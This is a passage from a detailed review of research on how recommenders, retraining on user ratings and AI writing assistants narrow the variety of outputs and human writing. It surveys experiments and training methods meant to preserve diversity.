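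Another problem is that the measure covers only the items a person has bought at least once. Someone who buys coffee five times and tea five times has a coefficient of 0, the most even score possible, and so does someone who buys only coffee. If the coffee and tea buyer then tries batteries once, their coefficient rises to 0.24, which counts as a loss of variety.

The papers' results also differed for the same recommender, SpectralCF, which made Amazon users moderately more alike in the 2025 simulations but was among the three systems that made them most alike in 2026. The two sets of simulations used differently filtered purchase data and retrained the systems on different spans of it. Both leave out prices and brand loyalty, and their simulated users follow good and bad recommendations equally often. The simulations show that individual and collective variety can change in opposite directions,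 but their percentages are poor forecasts for a real shop.

Studies of real platforms have found mixed effects on variety. Barlacchi and colleagues cite controlled experiments by Lee and Hosanagar at an online retailer, where recommendations based on similar customers' purchases increased individual variety but reduced collective variety. They also cite studies of Spotify by Anderson and colleagues and by Holtz and colleagues, in which recommendations reduced the variety of people's listening. Differences in the products, recommenders or measures could explain the conflicting results. Experiments on live platforms tend to be short, so they may miss effects that build up over many rounds of retraining.

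### When taste moves towards the model

Chaney and colleagues kept tastes fixed, as did the analyses of curated retraining. In October 2026, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, let them change. They describe each output x by a list of numbers, φ(x), which might record its subject or tone, and describe users' taste by a list u of the same length. The better the two lists match, the higher the reward. In each round, the model retrains on users' picks and reference data, and taste then moves towards the model's average output:

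p_new(x) = α p_ref(x) + (1 − α) p_old(x) H(x),

u_new = (1 − δ) u_old + δ × (average of φ(x) over p_new).

The first equation is the retraining formula with reference data, where α is the share of reference data and H is the selection factor. Here H uses the reward τ × (u · φ(x)), where τ is how strongly users act on their taste. The number δ sets how fast taste changes.

Wei and colleagues assume this drift in taste. They cite studies in which AI writing tools changed people's opinions and prose, but they don't estimate δ from human behaviour. The song and comment experiments can't be used to estimate it either, because they tested the effect of seeing other people's choices, not of repeated exposure to one style. The equation also leaves out boredom, which could push taste the other way, and any lasting preference that would pull taste back to where it started.

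In the story example, the drift speeds up the shift toward drama. Suppose the two styles have no features in common, τ is 1, δ is 0.1, and readers choose from very large sets without any reference data. Readers initially prefer drama 55% of the time. Starting from an even mix, dramatic stories make up 93% of the total after ten rounds, compared with 88% if tastes stayed fixed. By then readers prefer drama 61% of the time, and this eventually rises to 73%.

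Drift in readers' tastes can also reverse the outcome. If 10% of the stories are dramatic at the start, that share rises to 13% over three rounds because readers still prefer drama. But most of the stories they read are quiet, and they soon come to prefer quiet ones. Dramatic stories then decline until they disappear, although they would have taken over if tastes had stayed fixed. With δ at 0.01, tastes change too slowly to stop dramatic stories from taking over.

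Wei and colleagues call this kind of takeover winner lock-in. They proved that without reference data the loop can settle on any single output, with users' taste matched to it. They also proved that a leader is certain to win if it starts with a large enough share and taste starts close enough to it. For two styles with no features in common, the proof requires the leader to have at least 87.5% of the output, and more if choice sets are small. A style can also win without meeting these conditions, as quiet stories do in the example where drama loses, even though readers' taste starts out against them.

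### How much reference data prevents lock-in?

With enough reference data, the loop reaches the same outcome from every starting point. Wei and colleagues proved this for any α that satisfies

(1 − α)(L_p + 2L_w) < 1,

where L_p = 2e^(2τ)(2 + e^(2τ)) and L_w = 2τe^(4τ). L_p limits how much a change in the model's output can affect the next round, and L_w does the same for a change in taste. The term with L_w is the extra cost of letting taste drift.

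With τ at 1, the condition requires more than 99.7% reference data, but the story example needs far less. If the reference data is an even mix of the two styles and choice sets are very large, the two equations give a single outcome whenever α is at least τ/(2 + τ), which is one-third when τ is 1. Above that level, the stories always return to an even mix. With only 10% reference data, the loop settles at about 91% of one style or 91% of the other, depending on where it started.

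Wei and colleagues tested the loop on the CIFAR-10 photographs. In each of 20 rounds, an image generator produced 10,000 images, a simulated user picked 5,000, and the generator trained on 5,000 images drawn from the picks and the reference data. Without reference data, planes rose from about 10% of the generated images to over 95% when the user initially liked only planes, and the generator shifted towards cats when the user initially liked only cats. When 90% of each round's training data came from the reference data, an even mix of real photographs, the generated images stayed close to an even mix in both cases.

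The image runs support the claim about reference data, but they provide weaker evidence about drifting taste. With δ at 0.01, taste could move at most 18% of the way to a new position in 20 rounds, and the user started with an extreme preference for the class that won. Fixed tastes would have produced the same winners. A better test would start with users who mildly prefer one class and a generator that mostly produces another, then check whether the users come to prefer the other class. The mixed runs were also far outside the conditions the proof covers. With τ at 5, as in these experiments, the proof allows less than one picked image in ten billion, but the researchers used one in ten.

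They also ran the loop on text, using GPT-2 and AG News, a collection of news items about world affairs, sport, business, and science and technology. They report that these results also agreed with the theory. A program that recognises the four topics took the place of readers, so these runs provide no evidence about how people's tastes change.

### Choosing the reference data

If reference data determines the final outcome, a developer can use it to protect particular kinds of output. In Wei and colleagues' method, the developer sets a minimum share for each protected kind and a price for collecting each kind of example. The method finds the cheapest mix of reference data that meets the minimums even if users' picks contribute nothing. For kinds with no features in common, the guaranteed share is α times the kind's share of the reference data, just as it is with fixed tastes. If a third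 of the training data is reference data (α = 1/3), guaranteeing 8% frogs requires frogs to make up 24% of the reference data. The method repeats the calculation for many values of α and keeps the cheapest result.

The researchers tried this with a simulated user who initially liked only planes, and set a minimum of 8% each for frogs, horses, ships and trucks. They assigned made-up prices of 25 to 30 to each example of a protected class and 1 to each plane or car.

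| Reference data | Share of each round's training data | Cost per round | Smallest share of any protected class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even mix of classes | 50% | 41,000 | 5.9% |
| Even mix of classes | 80% | 65,600 | 9.7% |
| Mix chosen by the method | 33% | 44,043 | 8.4% |

The chosen mix cost a third less than the even mix that met the target. The real saving is probably smaller, because an even mix at about 67% would also have reached 8% if the shares change steadily between the two tested levels. That mix would have cost about 55,000, a quarter more than the chosen mix.

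The method protects only the kinds of output that a developer thinks to list. The cheapest reference data needs at most one more kind of example than there are protected features, so with four of the ten classes protected, it can leave out five. Whether those five survive would then depend entirely on users' picks.

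## Do people who work with these systems produce more similar work?

Reference data protects variety only if it comes from outside the loop, but many people now write with AI assistants. Suppose half of a model's training data is people's writing, and an assistant wrote a third of that text. Then only a third of the training data comes from outside the loop. People also judge new outputs against what they are used to reading, so assisted work could change their ratings too.

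### Writing with and without a tuned model

Padmakumar and He (2023), in *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, came closest to testing the effect of ratings, because they compared an assistant tuned on human feedback with an untuned one. They hired 38 experienced American writers to write essays of about 300 words on ten topics, such as whether college athletes should be paid. In each session, a writer completed one essay alone, one with the untuned GPT-3 and one with the tuned InstructGPT, in random order and on different topics. With either model, pressing the Tab key brought up five continuations, which the writer could accept, edit or ignore. The study produced 100 essays of each type.

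The writers relied on both models about equally. They accepted about 70% of the suggestions they requested from each, and the final essays contained slightly more text from GPT-3 (36%) than from InstructGPT (32%), so heavier use of InstructGPT can't explain the results.

Padmakumar and He had another model summarise each essay as a list of about seven key points. They then scored the similarity of essays on the same topic from 0 to 1, based on the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order.

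| | Alone | GPT-3 | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of key points | 0.154 | 0.158 | 0.166 |
| Similarity of full essays | 0.150 | 0.152 | 0.162 |
| Distinct key points | 79% | 78% | 74% |
| Distinct five-word sequences | 99.1% | 98.8% | 97.7% |

Essays written with InstructGPT were significantly more alike than those written with GPT-3 or without a model. GPT-3 had no significant effect on similarity, but most of its scores lie between those of the other two groups, so a small effect is possible. The significance tests assume that the essays' scores are independent, but each pairwise comparison affects the scores of both essays, and the same writers appear repeatedly, so the p-values are probably too low.

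The extra similarity came mainly from the text InstructGPT supplied. Its five suggestions resembled one another more than GPT-3's did (0.20 against 0.11), while the phrases people typed themselves were about as varied as when they wrote alone. Padmakumar and He take this as a hopeful sign that people were not absorbing the model's patterns, but each writer completed at most three sessions.

The experiment still doesn't isolate the effect of ratings, because tuning usually includes a supervised stage that can itself remove much of a model's variety, as it did with Olmo 3. Padmakumar and He also don't establish that OpenAI built the InstructGPT model they tested from the GPT-3 model they compared it with. Their result shows that the more heavily tuned of the two assistants reduced variety more.

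### Better stories that are more alike

Ratings of individual works can rise while the collection becomes less varied. *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024) describes an experiment in which 293 people in Britain wrote an eight-sentence story about an adventure at sea, in the jungle or on another planet. The researchers randomly assigned writers to work alone or let them request either one story idea or up to five from GPT-4. Writers could not copy and paste the ideas.

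Another 600 people rated the stories before learning which writers had been offered AI ideas. Stories by writers who could request five ideas scored 8.1% higher for novelty and 9.0% higher for usefulness than those by unaided writers. Usefulness covered how publishable a story was and how well it suited young readers. With one idea, the gains were 5.4% and 3.7%. Writers who scored lower on a separate word test of creativity benefited most.

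Both groups' stories were also closer to the average story in their own group. On a similarity scale from 0 to 100, the increase was 0.87 points with one idea and 0.72 with five. The unaided stories spanned only 8.1 points, so these increases equal 11% and 9% of that range.

A reader scoring one story at a time can find it novel without knowing that many other writers have used the same idea. A system that reused the highest-rated stories would tend to pick those written with AI help, and the scores would not show the loss of variety. Doshi and Hauser describe a social dilemma in which each writer has a reason to use the assistant even if the stories as a whole become less varied.

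The overlap can be much more obvious in brainstorming. *ChatGPT Decreases Idea Diversity in Brainstorming* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2025) reanalysed experiments by Lee and Chung in which people did creative tasks with or without ChatGPT and each submitted one idea. The ideas produced with ChatGPT were less varied across all five experiments. One task was to invent a toy using a brick and a fan. According to the Mack Institute's *New in Nature*, 94% of the ideas from people who used ChatGPT shared concepts with others. HR Dive reports that nine people independently named their toy "Build-a-Breeze Castle", while the ideas produced without AI were all unique.

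Overlap depends on the size of the group, so the 94% is not a general rate of repetition. If 2% of people would think of an idea, someone who proposes it has an 83% chance of being the only one in a group of ten, but only a 14% chance in a group of 100. Comparing assisted and unaided groups of similar size avoids this problem.

### How much of the work does the assistant do?

A short calculation shows why heavy use could narrow a group's work much more than light use. Let s be the share of each essay's points that come from the assistant. If one point is drawn at random from each of two essays, the chance that they match is

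(1 − s)²h + 2s(1 − s)c + s²m,

where h is the chance that two human points match, m the chance that two of the assistant's points match, and c the chance for one of each. Suppose h and c are 5% and m is 20%. If the assistant supplies a third of the points, the overall chance rises only from 5% to 6.7%. If it supplies nine-tenths, the chance reaches 17%.

In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) found a similar contrast between light and heavy users. They asked 100 Americans to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and gave 55 of them, chosen at random, access to GPT-4o-mini. Of these, 28 said they had generated less than 40% of their text with it, and 12 of the 55 declined to generate any. The researchers checked the reported usage against the logs. The light users' essays resembled those of people without access. The heavy users' essays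 formed a tight cluster and were 69% more likely to take no side than those of people without access.

Participants chose how much to use the model, so people with weaker opinions or less interest in the task may have relied on it more. Comparing everyone who was offered the model with everyone who wasn't would avoid this problem, but the main results compare only the heavy users with the people who weren't offered it.

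Heavy users said their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, but they were about as satisfied with their essays as people who wrote alone. Thumbs-up ratings based on satisfaction could therefore reward a system for writing that its users recognise as less their own.

### When the assistant only edits

People can also write a text and ask an assistant to polish it. In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) had three models rewrite 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 computer science abstracts, all from before ChatGPT's release. The main results cover two instructions, to rephrase and to correct syntax and grammar. The variance in writing complexity between texts fell significantly, by 18% to 51%, in ten of the twelve combinations of model, instruction and type of text. The fall was not statistically significant when Gemini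 Pro rephrased Reddit stories, and the variance rose by 23% when Llama 3 corrected abstracts, so editing does not always make texts more alike.

Sourati and colleagues report that the rewriting preserved meaning, because 87% of the similarity scores between original and edited texts were above 0.95. Abdulhai and colleagues disagree that editing preserves meaning. They gave three models 86 student essays on self-driving cars, written in 2021, along with an expert's comments on each. One student had concluded that the benefits did not outweigh the drawbacks. Claude Haiku, asked to correct only the grammar, changed this to say that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits. Swapping two words can reverse an argument while leaving most of the text unchanged, so a high similarity score is weak evidence that the edit preserved the author's view.

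The students' own revisions moved their essays short distances in many directions on a map of embeddings, while the models' edits moved them further and mostly in the same direction. This doesn't by itself show a loss of variety, because essays that all moved the same distance in the same direction would stay just as far apart. The fall in variance reported by Sourati and colleagues is more direct evidence of narrowing, but it concerns one feature of style.

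### Changes outside the laboratory

Sourati and colleagues also looked for changes in public writing, using about 318,000 Reddit stories, 380,000 local news articles and 80,000 abstracts, most of them from January 2018 to November 2024. In all three collections, the variance in complexity fell faster after ChatGPT appeared. Among abstracts it had already been falling, and the decline became nearly three times as steep. Only the news articles showed a significant immediate drop.

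The link to AI use is less consistent. The share of texts that a detection program classed as AI-written helped predict later changes in variance for abstracts and Reddit stories, but not for news. The Reddit result is fragile because the test fitted about 40 coefficients to about 60 months of data. There was also no comparison group without access to AI, so other changes, such as a different mix of people posting, could have contributed.

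AI may also affect how people judge one another's work. Abdulhai and colleagues studied reviews of about 9,000 papers submitted to a leading AI conference, comparing one review classed as human-written with one classed as AI-written for each paper. The AI-written reviews gave an average score of 4.43 and the human ones 4.13, a difference of 0.3, although the paper's abstract describes it as a full point. Human reviewers were 32% more likely to praise a paper's clarity, while the AI-written reviews were 136% more likely to mention reproducibility. If a model's reviews were used to choose the papers it learned from, the model would help set the standard for its own training data.

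### Do writers from different cultures converge?

The suggested text may suit some writers better than others. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) asked 60 people in India and 58 in the United States to write short English texts about a favourite food, a public figure and a festival, and an email asking for leave. Some participants, chosen at random, received suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o as they typed.

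The average similarity between Indian and American texts on the same task was 0.48 without AI suggestions and 0.54 with them. Texts also became more alike within each country, but by less. A program that guessed the writer's country was right 90.6% of the time for texts written without suggestions and 83.5% for texts written with them. On the emails, which contained few obvious cultural references, its accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%.

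Agarwal and colleagues compared assisted texts from one country with unassisted texts from the other to find the direction of the change. Suggestions moved Indian writing towards unassisted American writing more than they moved American writing towards unassisted Indian writing, though both effects were small. Both groups could have moved towards GPT-4o's style, which was already closer to American writing. The results are again less certain than the significance tests suggest, because the tests treat nearly 7,000 pairs of texts by 118 people as independent.

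Texts written with suggestions lost some cultural detail. An Indian participant writing alone about Diwali described worshipping the goddess Laxmi, while an assisted text described lights, sweets and a time for family. With suggestions, the Indian writers used a more varied vocabulary within each text, reaching the American level, even as Indian and American writing became more similar.

The evidence that suggestions changed people's choices of subject is weaker. GPT-4o always suggested Christmas first as a festival, but the assisted Indian writers chose it only slightly more often than the unassisted ones (14% compared with 12.5%). Three of the 36 assisted Indian writers chose sushi as their favourite food and none of the 24 unassisted ones did, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

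### Is a shared assistant enough to explain this?

When people use the same model, their work is likely to overlap somewhat, however that model was tuned. As Meincke told Knowledge at Wharton, the ideas "all come from the same underlying distribution". Doshi and Hauser's design made overlap especially likely, because every request on a topic used the same fixed prompt. But sharing a model doesn't always cause much narrowing. Padmakumar and He's GPT-3 users also shared a model, and their essays were at most slightly more alike. The amount of narrowing also depends on how varied the model's suggestions are.

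Short tasks could exaggerate or hide the effect. An eight-sentence story leaves little room to depart from a suggested plot, and Doshi and Hauser think the effect might weaken in longer stories. But someone who uses an assistant every day for years may start to imitate it, and none of these experiments lasted long enough to test this.

The models in these studies are also old by the standards of late 2026, but the newer ones did not reliably preserve more of the writer's text. GPT-5-mini, one of the newer models tested, changed the student essays more than Gemini 2.5 Flash or Claude Haiku did. All three moved the essays in a similar direction, even when the instructions asked for minimal edits. Terwiesch and Meincke recommend varying the prompts and using several models, but switching models may help less than expected because different companies' models often give similar answers.

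### When the assistant learns from its users

These experiments all used assistants that stayed the same throughout. Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026), in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, analysed mathematically what happens when an assistant also retrains on its users' writing. In their model, each writer has a preferred style r and adapts partly to the assistant's style q. Over time, the writer settles at

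(1 − λ)r + λq,

where λ is the strength of the pressure to conform. If λ is the same for everyone, the difference between two writers shrinks to (1 − λ) times the difference between their preferences. Retraining changes q, which moves all the writers together, but it doesn't change the distance between them.

Suppose one writer prefers 80% of their stories to be dramatic, another prefers 20%, and λ is 0.5. At first, 90% of the assistant's stories are dramatic. The last row of the table extends the model to ratings by assuming that the assistant retrains only on stories that readers, with their usual 55% preference for drama, pick from very large sets.

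| Assistant | Assistant's dramatic share | First writer | Second writer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 80% | 20% |
| Never retrained | 90% | 85% | 55% |
| Retrained on all the writers' stories | 50% | 65% | 35% |
| Retrained on readers' picks | 60% | 70% | 40% |

Sharing an assistant narrows the gap between the writers from 60 points to 30, with or without ratings. The ratings determine which style the writers move towards. Ratings could also narrow the gap further if they made suggestions more appealing and so increased λ. At a λ of 0.8, the gap would be 12 points. Thejaswi and colleagues assume that the writers' underlying preferences never change, so the writers don't converge completely when λ is below 1.

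### Which findings concern ratings?

Only Padmakumar and He compared assistants with different tuning, so theirs is the only experiment here that bears directly on whether training on ratings makes people's work more alike. Doshi and Hauser's results concern a different step in the loop, showing that readers can prefer the stories that reduce collective variety. Similarly, Abdulhai and colleagues' survey suggests that writers can be satisfied even when their work has lost some of their voice.

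The studies of brainstorming, editing and cultural convergence are evidence about what happens when people use the same assistant. Developers had probably tuned those assistants on human preferences, but the studies didn't compare them with untuned versions, so they can't show how much the tuning contributed to any similarity in people's work.

To test directly whether raters' preferences make people's writing more alike, researchers could make three copies of a model that had already gone through supervised fine-tuning. They would leave the first unchanged, tune the second on raters' real preferences, and tune the third on the same pairs of answers with the preferred answer picked at random. They would then randomly assign writers to the three copies. If essays became more alike only among writers using the second copy, the raters' choices would be the likely cause.

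## What keeps variety in a system that learns from ratings?

A system can lose variety while it collects ratings, picks examples to reuse, trains, or writes an answer. Developers can intervene at each stage, but a fix at one may not prevent losses at the next. For example, reference data can preserve a style during retraining without stopping a memory bank from always retrieving examples in a different style.

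### Showing raters a real choice

People can't reward an answer they never see. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) asked 15,000 people in five countries to pick their preferred answers to 60 everyday chatbot requests. The answers were chosen to reflect different values, and preferences varied widely within every country. When 21 language models answered the same requests in English, almost all leaned towards secular values and self-expression. Only 41% of people's preference scores fell within the range the models covered.

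Developers usually build a choice set by drawing each answer independently. On average, 15% of sets of four answers drawn this way contained at least one with traditional values, and 30% contained at least one that put economic and physical security first. When researchers instead asked a single model to write all four answers together so that they would "represent diverse values", the figures rose to 60% and 53%. Raising the temperature did not reliably help.

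They also tested whether a model could learn from these sets, replacing the raters with a judge model that always favoured one kind of value. After fine-tuning on independently drawn answers, the tuned models beat the originals only about half the time, even when the answers came from 21 different models. After fine-tuning on answers written together, they won about 70% to 90% of comparisons. Because the same judge picked the training answers and scored the results, the test shows that the models could learn the judge's preference from answers written together, but it doesn't show that real users would be happier.

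In the story example, better choice sets can stop the narrowing completely. If every pair contains one quiet and one dramatic story, readers pick the dramatic one 55% of the time, whatever the model's current mix. A model retrained on their picks therefore produces 55% dramatic stories after one round and stays at that level. With randomly drawn pairs, quiet stories eventually disappear. Pairing the stories this way works only if the developer knows that this difference is worth showing and the model can still write a good quiet story on request.

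Better choice sets don't protect variety in the same way when the ratings train a reward model. The reward model still learns the same gap of 0.2 from the mixed pairs, and RLHF with a β of 0.1 still turns an even split into 88% drama.

### Unrated material, exposure and groups

A system that mostly shows what people already like learns little about anything else. Suppose only 1% of 10,000 displayed stories are quiet, and readers approve of quiet stories 45% of the time. With 100 ratings, the system's estimate of that approval rate has a standard error of five percentage points. If the system reserves a tenth of its displays for an even mix of styles, it shows about 590 quiet stories and the standard error falls to two points. Readers then give 5,441 thumbs-up instead of 5,490, a drop of under 1%.

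The system must also correct for how often it showed each style, which it can do by recording the probability of each display and dividing each thumbs-up by that probability. Here a thumbs-up for a quiet story would count about 17 times and one for a dramatic story about 1.06 times, which restores the ratio of 45 to 55. Without the reserve, each thumbs-up for a quiet story would count 100 times, so a few accidental clicks could distort the result.

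Correcting for exposure makes the estimate accurate but doesn't determine how the system should use it. If the true figures are 55% for drama and 45% for quiet stories, a recommender that always shows the style with the higher figure will show only drama. Quiet stories still appear because of the reserved displays.

Keeping a record of who gave each rating helps when groups of raters want different things. Zhang and colleagues used their method to collect Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people. At least ten people judged the same answers to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see where raters disagree. If 55% of readers always want drama and 45% always want quiet, a developer with such records can train a separate reward for each group, or divide shared outputs between them. Splitting the ratings leaves less data for each group, however. With ten equal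 groups, the random error in each group's estimate is about three times as large.

### Choosing examples that differ

When a system picks stored examples for a prompt, it can trade each example's rating against its similarity to those it has already picked. Researchers in information retrieval call this maximal marginal relevance. One version scores each candidate as

0.7 × rating − 0.3 × highest similarity to anything already picked.

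Suppose four stories have ratings of 0.95, 0.93, 0.90 and 0.80. The first three resemble one another at 0.9, and the fourth resembles each of them at 0.2. The first story has the highest rating, so the system takes it. The others then score as follows:

| Story | Rating | Similarity to the first pick | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second | 0.93 | 0.9 | 0.38 |
| Third | 0.90 | 0.9 | 0.36 |
| Fourth | 0.80 | 0.2 | 0.50 |

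The system takes the fourth story next. The two chosen stories have an average rating of 0.875, compared with 0.94 for the two most highly rated stories. The system would choose the fourth story as long as the weight on ratings is below about 0.84, so the result doesn't depend on a finely tuned weight.

The rule can also select poor examples. With the weights above, the fourth story would be chosen over the second even if the fourth were rated only 0.64. A minimum rating prevents this, but it also excludes any style that raters consistently undervalue. If the similarity measure compares topics, the system may pick a sea story and a city story written in the same voice. No selection rule can retrieve a quiet story if the bank doesn't contain one.

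A related approach selects training examples by counting the kinds they cover. *PRISM* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a training method unrelated to the PRISM dataset, collects candidate answers from several models. For creative writing, it sorts the candidates into clusters by embedding, then repeatedly adds the one that covers the most new clusters. This procedure always reaches at least 63% of the best possible coverage. Replacing the selected examples with random ones lowered the trained models' embedding diversity by 3.6 to 4.6 points on a scale of 0 to 100, and judge models' quality scores by 2.9 to 8.8. In a small check by people, 43% of maths problems had at least three distinct solutions in the training data with this selection, compared with 28% without it.

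A quality-diversity archive applies a stricter version of the same trade-off. The developer divides possible outputs into cells, such as quiet sea stories and dramatic city stories, and the archive keeps the best-rated output in each. The system makes new outputs by varying the stored ones, and each new output competes only with the one already in its cell. In effect, the archive treats two outputs as identical if they share a cell and as entirely different if they don't. If the first three stories above shared a cell and the story rated 0.80 were in another, the archive would keep the 0.80 story and, from the first three, only the one rated 0.95. It would keep both however large the gap between their ratings.

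*Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a method of this type by Bradley and colleagues in which a language model judges quality. The number of ratings needed grows with the number of features. Five features with four values each make 1,024 cells, so 100 ratings per cell would take more than 100,000 ratings. Ratings can still narrow the outputs within a cell, and nothing protects variety in a feature that nobody listed.

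### Rewarding rare answers in training

Lanchantin and colleagues' own method, usually called DivPO, changes which pairs of answers a model learns from. Ordinary preference tuning on sampled answers often compares the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one. DivPO works in four steps:

1. The model writes a pool of answers to a prompt, and a reward model scores them.
2. Answers within a set fraction ρ of the score range from the top form the preferred group, and those within ρ of the bottom form the rejected group.
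3. The method takes the most unusual answer from the preferred group and the most ordinary one from the rejected group.
4. The model trains on that pair with DPO.

DivPO can use the model's own probabilities, word counts or a judge model to decide which outputs are unusual. When Lanchantin and colleagues repeatedly asked Llama-3.1-8B to invent a person, it chose the name Astrid more than 10% of the time. They then trained the model in several ways and generated 10,000 people with each version. Distinct first names, cities and jobs averaged 8.5% of the valid outputs after DPO with fresh samples and 54.1% after DivPO, with about the same quality scores from the reward model. The paper's headline gain of 45.6% is the difference in percentage points, which is a more than sixfold increase in variety.

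The evidence from stories is weaker. The paper reports a 74.6% gain in story diversity over DPO, with a 6.4% loss in quality, but the model in that test wrote only lists of five keywords for a story title. When the original Llama model wrote full paragraphs from the keywords, the number of distinct words rose by about 15% at the same setting and quality fell by about 2%. The researchers did not measure whether the plots differed.

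DivPO also protects unusual answers only if they score well. The four stories above score from 0.80 to 0.95, so with ρ at 30%, the preferred group contains the stories at 0.95 and 0.93, and the rejected group contains only the distinctive story at 0.80. Maximal marginal relevance would have picked that story second, but DivPO trains the model to avoid it.

### Separating variety from caution

Soft preference learning, the method that Slocum and colleagues propose, gives separate weights to the two things that β controls in RLHF, variety and closeness to the starting distribution:

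average reward + α × entropy(π) − β × cross-entropy(π, π_ref).

The cross-entropy term charges the model for writing what the starting model would have found unlikely. Setting α equal to β gives back ordinary RLHF. In general, if a share p of raters prefers an answer to its only rival, the best solution is

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(β/α) × p^(1/α).

When α is 1, raters' shares are no longer raised to a high power, and when β is 0.1, the starting mix has little influence. If 80% of stories were dramatic at the start and 55% of readers preferred drama, 58% would be dramatic after training, compared with 97% under ordinary RLHF with the same β.

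Soft preference learning has an effect similar to raising the temperature, but it flattens the probabilities of complete answers and keeps the answers in the same order of likelihood. Raising the temperature flattens the choice of each word separately, so a long answer can go wrong at any point. Slocum and colleagues tested their method on a 7-billion-parameter chat model, pairing each of three measures of quality with each of three measures of variety. In all nine pairings, it gave a better trade-off than DPO with a higher temperature, and in six it also beat more careful ways of sampling.

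In maths, the method outperformed DPO only on hard problems. It solved 10% more of them than DPO when both had 128 attempts, and needed only 84 attempts to match DPO's result. Quality also fell when α was high, so the researchers recommend a setting between ordinary tuning and full proportional representation. Of their three measures of variety, the one for content changed least, and it fell at the highest temperatures.

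### Giving every good answer the same chance

GX-Chen and colleagues aim for equal probabilities among all answers above a quality threshold. Their method picks the most probable good answer, z, as an anchor, and replaces the reward of every other good answer y with

R(z) + β × (log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y)).

The rarer a good answer was at the start, the larger its bonus. In the RLHF solution, the bonus exactly cancels the effect of the answer's starting probability, so every good answer ends up equally likely. If the starting mix were 80% dramatic stories and 20% quiet ones, and both styles passed the threshold, a β of 0.1 would give quiet stories a bonus of 0.14, and the target would be an even split.

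This split holds if each style counts as one answer, but real training works on individual texts. If a model can write a thousand good dramatic stories and only ten good quiet ones, giving each text equal probability makes 99% of the output dramatic. The method could therefore add many versions of the same idea.

The results are consistent with this. In the test on open-ended questions described earlier, word variety was 0.54 to 0.57 with the new reward, compared with 0.51 for the better of two ordinary methods on that measure. The average number of distinct answers rose from 3.9 to between 4.1 and 4.6, depending on the form of the KL penalty, with each figure accurate to within about a quarter of an answer. Embedding diversity stayed below the untuned model's level. On their project page, GX-Chen and colleagues describe the method as improving diversity with no loss of quality, which is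 fair for wording but too strong for substance. In a test on drug molecules, the method found slightly more distinct high-scoring molecules than the standard one (6,834 against 6,569), but they fell into no more structurally different groups.

When the model only had to answer 1 or 2, there was no such gap between wording and substance, and in many runs with the rescaled reward it kept giving each answer about half the time.

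### Dividing the reward by frequency

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* proposes inverse probability scaling, which resembles the correction for exposure. The method divides each answer's reward by its frequency in the current batch, which offsets the advantage common answers get from being reinforced more often. If 12 of 16 correct solutions use algebra and 4 use geometry, each algebra solution earns 1/0.75, or 1.33, and each geometry solution earns 1/0.25, or 4. Both groups receive a total of 16, so neither gains from being common. The paper proves that, without a KL penalty, the target probability of each answer is proportional to its reward.

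The paper tested this on three kinds of puzzle with known sets of valid answers, such as finding every causal diagram that fits some data. It measured the share of valid answers that each trained model found.

| Puzzle | Standard training | With inverse probability scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Causal diagrams | 16.0% | 43.9% |
| Three-dimensional structures | 31.6% | 90.0% |
| Logical programs | 9.5% | 60.7% |

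These are gains in substance, since each valid answer was a different solution. They don't transfer easily to free text. If no two stories in a batch are identical, they all have the same frequency and dividing by it changes nothing, so a developer would first need a reliable way to sort stories into kinds. The results also varied with batch size. At one setting, the figure for causal diagrams was 44% with batches of 16, 26% with 32 and 42% with 64.

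Another difficulty with user ratings is that a Bradley–Terry reward has no natural zero. Rewards of 1.2 and 1.0 give shares of 55% and 45%. Adding 10 to both doesn't change any predicted choice, but it changes the shares to 50.5% and 49.5%. Using e^r as the reward would avoid this, because adding a constant to r would then leave the shares unchanged.

### Which distribution is right?

The methods differ in what a perfectly trained model should produce. In the table, 80% of stories are dramatic at the start, the preference for drama is 55%, and β is 0.1. Each style counts as a single answer.

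| Method | Target | Dramatic share |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RLHF or DPO | Starting mix, with preferences strongly amplified | 97% |
| Soft preference learning, α = 1 | Close to raters' shares | 58% |
| Inverse probability scaling, reward e^r, no KL penalty | Proportional to reward | 55% |
| Reward rescaling, both styles above the threshold | Equal shares for all good answers | 50% |
| DivPO | Similar chances for high-scoring answers | No exact value |

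None of these targets suits every request. Matching raters' shares makes sense when people have different tastes, but on a factual question that 40% of raters get wrong, it would keep producing the wrong answer 40% of the time. Equal shares work well for a student who wants to see every valid proof, but would work badly for a recommender if almost nobody wanted one of the options that passed the threshold.

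### Asking for a distribution

Users can't retrain a commercial model, but they can change the request. In verbalized sampling, the user asks for several answers with a probability for each, such as five jokes about coffee and how likely each one is. Zhang and colleagues, who proposed the method alongside their theory of typicality bias, argue that a tuned model still gives its most typical response, but that the typical response to this request is a varied list. To get more unusual answers, the user can also ask for ones with probabilities below some limit.

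In creative-writing tests, the method produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much diversity as asking for one answer at a time. It also raised human evaluation scores by 25.7% and recovered 66.8% of the untuned model's diversity. More capable models benefited more. The drawbacks are small, though answer quality fell when the list was too long.

Other research also suggests that models can describe variety better than they produce it. In *CogGym* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro predicted how people's answers to psychology experiments would be distributed. For text experiments, the median divergence from the human answers was 0.11 when the model stated the distribution and 0.29 when researchers sampled ten answers. Ten answers give only a rough estimate of a distribution, which probably exaggerates the gap. *BehaviorBench* (2026) also found that most general-purpose models described a population's answers more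 accurately than they simulated them.

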